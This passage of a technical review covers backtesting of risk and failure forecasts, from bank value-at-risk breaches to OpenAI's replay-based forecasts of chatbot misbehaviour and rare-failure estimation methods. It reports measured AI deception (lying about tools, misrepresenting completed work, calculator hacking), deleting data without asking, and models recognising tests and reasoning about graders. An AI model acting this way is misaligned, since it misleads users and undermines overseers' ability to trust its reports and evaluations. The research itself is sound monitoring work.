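The Swiss bank UBS is an extreme case. It had 16 breaches of its 99% estimate in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a trade-press report from that year. It reported 29 for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008. The years without a breach were already a warning that the estimates were much too high for calm markets. If each day had independently had a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of none in nine years would have been less than one in a billion. A tester worried only about too many breaches would have mistaken the high estimates for prudence.

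Part of that apparent prudence arose because banks' daily results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, while the value at risk covered only changes in the value of their positions. Counting breaches also leaves out their size. The finance professor Jorion puts UBS's losses on mortgage-backed securities in 2007 alone at $19 billion.

O'Brien and Szerszen attribute the crisis breaches to the slow adjustment of the banks' value-at-risk estimates. At least three quarters of the variation in the size of the banks' daily results came from fluctuations lasting less than three months, while most of the variation in the estimates came from longer ones. The banks used between one and five years of past data, and their market data were about a month old on average.

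The researchers also calculated what simpler methods would have estimated from each bank's own past results. Historical simulation on two years of results had a breach rate of 1.4% before the crisis. During the crisis it had far too many breaches, and they came in clusters. A GARCH model, which accounts for changes in volatility, did better. Its breach rate was 0.9% before the crisis, and during the crisis it had fewer breaches than historical simulation and they did not cluster, but the rate was still above 1%.

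For three of the banks, the estimates were much too low during the crisis but still useful, because days with higher estimates tended to have larger gains or losses. The other two banks' estimates had no significant relation to the size of gains or losses. Like the first three banks' estimates, a scenario set may rank periods correctly by risk even when its failure rates are wrong.

The daily record covers several thousand trading days over about ten years, but only two crises. O'Brien and Szerszeń mention an earlier study of six banks between 1998 and 2000, which found the same pattern of cautious estimates followed by a cluster of breaches, this time after Russia's debt default. A follow-up, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks' estimates were too high again after the later crisis.

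### Two classifiers from 2015

Researchers can test prediction models in a similar way using dated tables of personal or medical records. Namkoong and colleagues, whose measure of stability appeared above, consider an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict which people will use healthcare. The analyst trains two standard models, a random forest and gradient-boosted decision trees. They report that the two models had almost the same accuracy on other data from 2015 but very different accuracy on data from 2016 to 2018.

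An analyst who compared them only on a random sample of the 2015 data would have had no reason to prefer either. Resampling those data with equal weights would not have helped, because on average it reproduces the same near-tie. The analyst needed either older data, to run a backtest from an earlier year, or scenarios that changed the mix of people. Changing the mix worked on this survey with one choice of variables but was misleading with another.

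This result comes from only one survey and one pair of models. It shows that two models with equal scores today can score very differently later, but not how often this happens.

### How much of a drop reweighting could have foreseen

When performance falls between two dates, a backtest can also show which kind of shift was responsible. Let P and Q be the old and new mixes of inputs, and let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the average loss on inputs of kind x before and after. Then:

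new loss − old loss = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]·r_P(x) + Σ Q(x)·[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix of inputs, and the second is the effect of a changed outcome given the input. Reweighting the log can reproduce only the first sum, because it changes the weights on past losses but not the losses themselves.

In the earlier example, the share of tool tasks rose to 40% just as a new database doubled the error rate on those tasks, and the overall error rate rose by 7.8 points. The changed mix accounts for 3.0 points and the new database for 4.8, so even a tester who knew the new mix exactly could have predicted less than 40% of the rise. This split depends on which change is counted first. If the database is counted first, it adds only 1.2 points and the changed mix adds 6.6. Counting the mix first is right for judging a reweighted scenario set, because the tester has only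 the old error rates.

In practice, the tester doesn't know the new mix of inputs in advance. A useful backtest therefore compares the error rate that actually followed with three figures: the error rate in the old log, the rate the tester forecast by guessing the new mix, and the rate obtained in hindsight by reweighting the log to the mix that arrived. If the hindsight figure is close to the actual rate and the forecast is not, the tester guessed the mix badly. If the hindsight figure is far off, either the same inputs now lead to different outcomes or the weights left out something important.

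Reweighting old data fails for inputs that never occurred in it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this by comparing the old and new data on inputs that are common in both. It attributes a drop in performance to three causes: familiar but harder inputs becoming more frequent, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent before. Reweighting can reliably predict only the effect of the first.

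The evidence from tabular data is not encouraging for reweighting. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets, which make up its WhyShift benchmark, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. Most of its comparisons were between places, such as US states, so the mix of shifts could be different over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured changes over time in five dated data sets, including news articles and patient records. Performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period, but that figure does not separate the effects of different kinds of shift.

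A person's income or illness depends on many things that a table leaves out, which may be why P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data. A request to a language model usually contains more of the information that determines a good reply, though a customer's question would not include the fact that the shop had shortened its return period.

### Thirteen months of prompts to a chatbot

Seegmiller and Preum ran the largest backtest on language-model prompts so far. They used 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, keeping only the first prompt and reply of each. They fine-tuned 81 models and compared them in 192 settings, of which 64 tested a change over time, 56 a change of user group and 72 a change of region. Their small models lost 73% of their comparisons on average.

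The tests over time used conversations sorted by date and divided into 12 equal parts, called "months" although they cover different lengths of time. One model was trained on conversations up to an earlier month, and another on the same number of conversations from a period that also included the test month. Both models then answered prompts from the test month that neither had seen, and GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie.

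They measured how similar the old and new prompts were with MAUVE, which sorts texts into groups by meaning and compares how two collections are spread over the groups. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar.

| Kind of change | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
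| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The headline figure of 73% is the average of three loss rates, and it poorly describes what happened over time. In the comparisons over time, models with older data lost 44% and won 37%. Excluding ties, they lost about 54%, which is close to even. The disadvantage tended to grow with the age of the data. In one case, a model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7.

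The similarity scores are more directly relevant to scenario sets. If the distribution of prompts had not changed over time, a random sample of past prompts would have scored near 0.96 for similarity to the later ones. The actual average was 0.54, so a tester who resampled the old conversations would have had prompts clearly different from those that arrived. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. A tester could partly imitate that change by giving more weight to the long, detailed prompts already in the log, but the study did not try this.

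MAUVE does not reliably predict how much harm a change does. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate across groups was twice as high. The test design probably explains part of this. In the tests over time, both models could learn from the earlier months, so some of their training data was similar. In the other tests, one model learned only from the group or region being tested, and the other only from a different one.

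The counterparts may have had a further advantage. Heavy users often sent the same template with small variations, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a group's training prompts could have included near-copies of the test prompts. The recorded replies also came from a range of OpenAI models. If newer models wrote more of the later replies, the counterpart had better replies to imitate, and some of its advantage over time came from those replies rather than the prompts.

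The experiment is most informative for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' conversations. It gives such a company good reason to expect that conversations from the group it will serve are more useful than the same number from elsewhere. Using a larger model did not remove the problem within the range tested. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 45% of comparisons over time, and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 44%.

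The study is much weaker evidence about frontier systems, which are far larger and are trained on far more varied data. The small models learned to imitate replies by OpenAI's models from at most 10,000 examples each, so a narrow set of examples could influence them heavily. The judge also only compared two replies, and both could have been good or both wrong. The study therefore cannot show whether a frontier model's error rate would have risen between 2023 and 2024. To find that out, a tester would have to give the same model each month's prompts and grade every reply against the same standard.

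The 64 tests over time are also not independent, because they reuse the same 12 parts of a single record. That record covers one free service during thirteen months when chatbots were still new to many people. Another service, or the same one two years later, might change faster or hardly at all.

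## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

Williams and colleagues tested replay on frontier models at OpenAI, using a method they call deployment simulation. They replayed conversations from one version of ChatGPT through its successor, forecast how often the successor would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. Their study is the main evidence on whether replay predicts the failures of a deployed language model, but OpenAI was studying its own models, with private data and its own graders.

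The study grew out of a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and uses refined versions of its categories of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, makes the modest claim that the earlier research had been able to predict whether a rate would rise very sharply.

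### How the forecast is made

1. Draw users' messages at random from the previous model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and write a grading prompt for any that matter.
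4. Freeze all the grading prompts and grade the replies. The share that shows a given behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, grade a sample of the model's real replies with the same prompts and compare the two rates.

The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, so the new model continues a conversation that it might have taken in a different direction. The test also stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully.

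They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases:

| Model | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The data exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the models directly. They also exclude OpenAI's employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The results therefore cover ordinary chat much better than office work or programming.

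The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last reply in each conversation. For the deceptive behaviours, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the answer.

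Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, which adds 10 cases per 100,000 to both rates. If the true rate of a behaviour rises from 1 to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate will rise from 11 to 15. A forecast of no change would seem to be off by a factor of 1.4 instead of 5.

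### Scoring rules and baselines

For most comparisons, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and of 5 are both off by a factor of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases found among N replies.

Their formal tests use a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If p is the forecast and k is the share of real replies that showed the behaviour, then:

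score = −[k·log p + (1 − k)·log(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is p = k. The score gives most weight to common behaviours. Missing a rate of 200 per 100,000 by a factor of two adds about a hundred times as much to the score as missing a rate of 2 per 100,000 by the same factor.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses an OpenAI test consisting of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The test scores are not rates of misbehavior in real use, so for each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and real rates. With only three points per line, this forecast is rather weak at predicting exact rates.

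### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of change. Across three launches, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

Part of this gap comes from one category, extremism. No model produced extremist content in reply to the difficult prompts, so that test wrongly predicted no change at all three launches. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for only one launch, GPT-5.4, which accounts for 4 of the 13 cases. The simulation got all four right. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult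 prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

The forecasts of exact rates were more mixed, as these examples from GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
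| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rates. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

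Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

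In the formal test, the simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Changes of this size matter most when deciding whether to release, but looking only at these behaviours favours the simulation, because the old rates, which assume no change, were certain to be wrong for them. The simulation had the smaller error for only three of the other nine behaviours, and a tester doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

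The average also depends heavily on fabricated facts, the most common behaviour. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. OpenAI has since described its grader for fabricated facts as less precise than the others, so the test is weak evidence either way about whether the simulation helps.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in these releases. Their automated audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the same audit would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, a rate that should produce about 20 cases in 700,000 conversations. Their audit of real traffic found none. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with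 at least ten cases in the sample, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak support for that.

### Changes made after release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. However, their scoring window was due to open seven days after release and began on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

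After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. They had miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts and copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Forecasts | Better than old rates | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
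| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, baselines corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues calculated the p-values by taking the difference in score for each behaviour and averaging the differences under every combination of plus and minus signs. With nine behaviours there are 512 combinations, and 24 of them gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average, so p = 24/512 = 0.047. They write that this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they registered before release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

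These disclosures are a good reason to trust the figures. They also show that the margin was small, since one copying error changed whether the simulation's average score was better or worse than that of the old rates. The paper's June and July 2026 versions report the same results.

### Errors from the environment and errors from the prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because users start sending different messages, or because the test environment differs from the live service. After release, the tester can separate these causes with a third measurement, made by replaying conversations from the new model's own traffic through that model in the test environment.

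Suppose the developers of the support assistant test a replacement that gets 1% of simple questions and 8% of tool tasks wrong. In the log, 10% of conversations are tool tasks. After release, tool tasks rise to 20% of conversations, and the replacement gets 14% of them wrong because the live order database often times out.

| Measurement | Conversations | Environment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
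| Forecast | From before release | Test | 1.7% |
| Replay after release | From after release | Test | 2.4% |
| Real rate | From after release | Live | 3.6% |

The forecast and the later replay differ only in their prefixes, so the prefix error is 2.4/1.7, a factor of 1.41. The replay and the real rate differ only in their environment, so the environment error is 3.6/2.4, a factor of 1.5. The full error is the product of the two, a factor of 2.12.

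The two errors can also cancel. If the share of tool tasks had fallen to 5%, the real rate would have been 1.65%, very close to the forecast of 1.7%, even though tool tasks still failed almost twice as often in the live service as in the test.

When Williams and colleagues split the GPT-5.4 errors in this way, the environment accounted for most of the largest ones. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since removed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Tools are a harder problem, because what a search or a file system returns depends on things outside the conversation. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so a small difference in how that tool worked could plausibly change the rate of calculator hacking a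 great deal.

OpenAI regards this as good news, because developers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the prefix errors may have been small because the releases were close together and served mostly the same users. A model that can do something new may attract messages that the old traffic does not contain.

### Long and recent windows

For most behaviours, the rate varied a lot while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within one release was larger than the median change from one release to the next. The new model mattered more only among the largest changes.

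They caution that OpenAI also adjusted its services during each release, for example by updating the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation). Chance must have contributed too. If the GPT-5.2 sample was spread evenly over its 52 days, each week had about 27,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would occur once or twice in such a week, so its measured rate could easily double or drop to zero by chance.

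Still, the variation helps explain why Williams and colleagues came to think recent prefixes might have been better. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from mid-December to the end of January and included the holidays, while the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from two weeks in March. Some changes between releases that the simulation did not predict may have been changes in traffic, which no replay of old conversations could have shown.

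OpenAI can make up for a shorter window by drawing more conversations from the same fortnight, but most developers can't. Even calculator hacking, at GPT-5.4's rate, would occur only three or four times in the support assistant's entire log of 10,000 conversations. A company with a log that small can use replay to estimate the rates of common errors, but not of the rare misbehaviour that OpenAI studied.

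### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic. To test how well they could make these forecasts without it, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations were two to three years old, and Seegmiller and Preum had found drifting prompts in them.

The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't read a model's chain of thought. When the grader worked without it, the average error for the deceptive behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

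In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. Replaying the old conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model had behaved that way when users had those conversations. Replay can therefore reveal a failure new to the model, as long as old messages can trigger it.

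Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours they associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, as for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight deceptive behaviours they tracked, which include these six. A few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. It is still plausible that WildChat forecasts these behaviours less accurately, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

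Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented conversations, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement can't show that either test predicts how other companies' models behave in use, because Sheahan and Carroll had rates from real use only for OpenAI's models. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The second judge they tried gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

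### Simulated tools

Replay is hardest for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which change files or contact other systems. It is often impossible to restore the exact state of those systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulator could draw on four sources:

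- The original session. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary fault. This helps less when the new agent takes a different path.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection.
- A database of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

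To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

A convincing imitation may still give the wrong failure rates, so OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself. The misbehaviour rates in the replays were close to those in the real sessions, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

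The later test for GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a real forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated sessions predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' actual use of the new model, it saw increases of a similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an almost finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

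In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol judged realism and mistook the simulated session for the real one only 42% of the time. The lower figure could mean that a more capable judge detects flaws an earlier one missed, though the sessions and the simulator may also have changed.

### Whether the model recognises a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues measured such recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real conversations, replayed ones and various standard tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched it for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade the model.

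| Measure | Real use | Replay | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Standard tests are easy to recognise by features such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly homework, or users trying out what it could do. These results are strong evidence that ordinary chat prefixes remove the obvious clues. They don't show that a model could never tell a replay from real use, because the classifier judged conversations one at a time and never had to choose between a replay and its original.

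In *How we measure alignment*, an undated post that discusses the later GPT-6.2, OpenAI warns that in agentic work, inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal the simulation to the model and influence its behaviour. It also reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it, and the test could overstate or understate how well the model behaves in real use. OpenAI concludes that it must keep checking whether simulations still predict live behaviour as models improve.

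### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its safety reports. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, it called the method experimental and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It expressed more confidence in the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, citing the study by Williams and colleagues.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that flaws common to both would largely cancel. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in disallowed replies about mental health. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed.

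OpenAI also measured the environment error before release by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the deceptive behaviours. Several of the deceptive behaviours had errors too large to be due to chance. Any developer can run this check in advance, because it needs only the old model and its log.

The GPT-5.6 card does not score the previous forecasts. OpenAI writes that it had changed its simulation too much since April to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with that model's real rates, and that it will prioritize such comparisons in future. In *GPT-5.6*, the outside commentator thezvi welcomed the shift from difficult prompts towards real traffic, but complained that changes of method had made many of the card's measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards. To score its forecasts after release,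 a company has to keep the old version of its simulation and graders running until the outcomes are known.

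## Failures that the record cannot contain

A log from an old system can lack a failure of the new one for three reasons. The failure may be so rare that it has not happened yet, in which case a longer log helps. It may also depend on something only the new system can do, or arise because people use or attack the new system differently, and a longer log does not help with either of these.

### Failures too rare to appear

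Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the developers replay a random sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. If they see none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. A service with 50 million conversations a day would average five such failures daily.

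Some failures are rare because few people send the message that triggers them, and others because the model replies badly to a common message only once in many attempts. A replay that draws one reply per message will usually miss the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely reply, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

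If the log already contains the failures, the developers can find more of them by looking where failures are likely. Suppose 100 of 1 million recorded conversations contain a privacy leak, and reviewers can read 10,000. A random sample would contain one leak on average, and the standard error would be as large as the estimate. In stratified sampling, the developers first divide the conversations into groups. Here one group is the 10,000 conversations flagged by an automatic filter, which contain 80 of the leaks, and the other is the remaining 990,000. The reviewers read 5,000 from each group. To correct for the uneven sampling, each leak found in a flagged conversation counts as 10,000/5,000 = 2 leaks, and each leak found elsewhere counts as 990,000/5,000 = 198.

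The corrected estimate is right on average, but its standard error falls only from about 100 leaks to 63, because of the 20 leaks that the filter missed. Nine times out of ten, the reviewers find none of those and estimate about 80 leaks in total. When they find one, the estimate rises to about 280.

Importance sampling selects each conversation with its own probability, usually based on a risk score, and corrects for this by weighting each result by the inverse of that probability. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes such a system, which has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views on an online platform go to content that breaks the rules. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) concludes that neither stratified sampling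 nor importance sampling is always better. Stratified sampling is robust if the groups reflect real differences, while importance sampling is efficient if failures are rare and the scores are reliable. Testers can limit the weights by drawing part of the sample from the ordinary distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does, and drawing a tenth of it this way keeps every weight at 10 or below.

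### Sampling from a less safe model

Sorting the log doesn't help with replies that the model almost never writes. Angell and colleagues instead draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference:

estimated rate = average of h(y) · p(y)/q(y) over the sampled replies y

Here p(y) is the probability that the tested model writes reply y, q(y) is the probability that the less safe version does, and h(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model answers a certain message harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version does so once in 10. About 50 of 500 replies from the less safe version will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

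The less safe version is the tested model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations. The vector is computed from the difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires that the less safe version can write every harmful reply the tested model could write, and often enough for it to appear in the sample.

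Another model reworded each request 25 times, and the rewordings were not designed to make it more harmful. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. A log contains each question only in the words that customers used, so even a very precise estimate for those words may be far off for the next customer's wording.

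In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular words. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. But their two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the smaller model's estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time.

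Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a second one. They generate more continuations of unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activations. How much sampling this saves depends on how well those activations predict the failure.

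### Extrapolating to rare failures

Another approach is to measure the failure where it is common and extend the trend to where it is rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared this with reweighting. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write secure code, which made insecure code rare. They then reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the probability of each next token, and kept going past the original model until insecure code was common. Let α measure how far they went, with −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. From 1,024 programs written at one high value of α, they estimated the failure rate P(α) and the slope s of its logarithm, and then calculated the rate at a lower value β:

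log P(β) = log P(α) + (β − α)·s

This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way down. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, which sometimes took hundreds of thousands of programs.

Reweighting the same 1,024 programs doesn't require fitting a straight line, but the estimate can be badly wrong if those programs don't include the failures that make up the true rate. In one task, the true failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000. Extrapolation gave 1.3 times that rate, while reweighting gave about 1/75 of it because the batch contained none of the insecure programs found in the direct count. In another task, the batch covered 90% of the failures, and reweighting was off by a factor of 1.3 while extrapolation was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues report both estimates so that each can be checked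 against the other.

Developers can also extrapolate across messages, from the riskiest in a small sample to the riskiest they should expect after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p that the model responds to each message with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
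3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of messages expected after release.

Suppose the failure probability is at least 0.06% for the riskiest 1 in 100 messages and at least 1.1% for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.0 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the share shrinks tenfold. Extending the line to the riskiest 1 in 100,000 gives a score of −0.5, or a failure probability of 19%.

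Jones and colleagues tested this with questions that a language model wrote about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence, not the probability that it would give any harmful answer, which took less computation but was less realistic.

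The forecast assumes that messages come from the same distribution before and after release, and that the trend continues. A failure with a quite different cause, which none of the ten riskiest messages can trigger, could break that trend without warning.

When messages that trigger a failure are very hard to find, importance sampling may find none and estimate the failure's probability as zero. To avoid this, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often they would produce the failure. This method needs no example of a triggering message, but it treats parts of the activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate rare events in small models with one to four layers. They add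 that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a disaster would do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Failures that need a new ability

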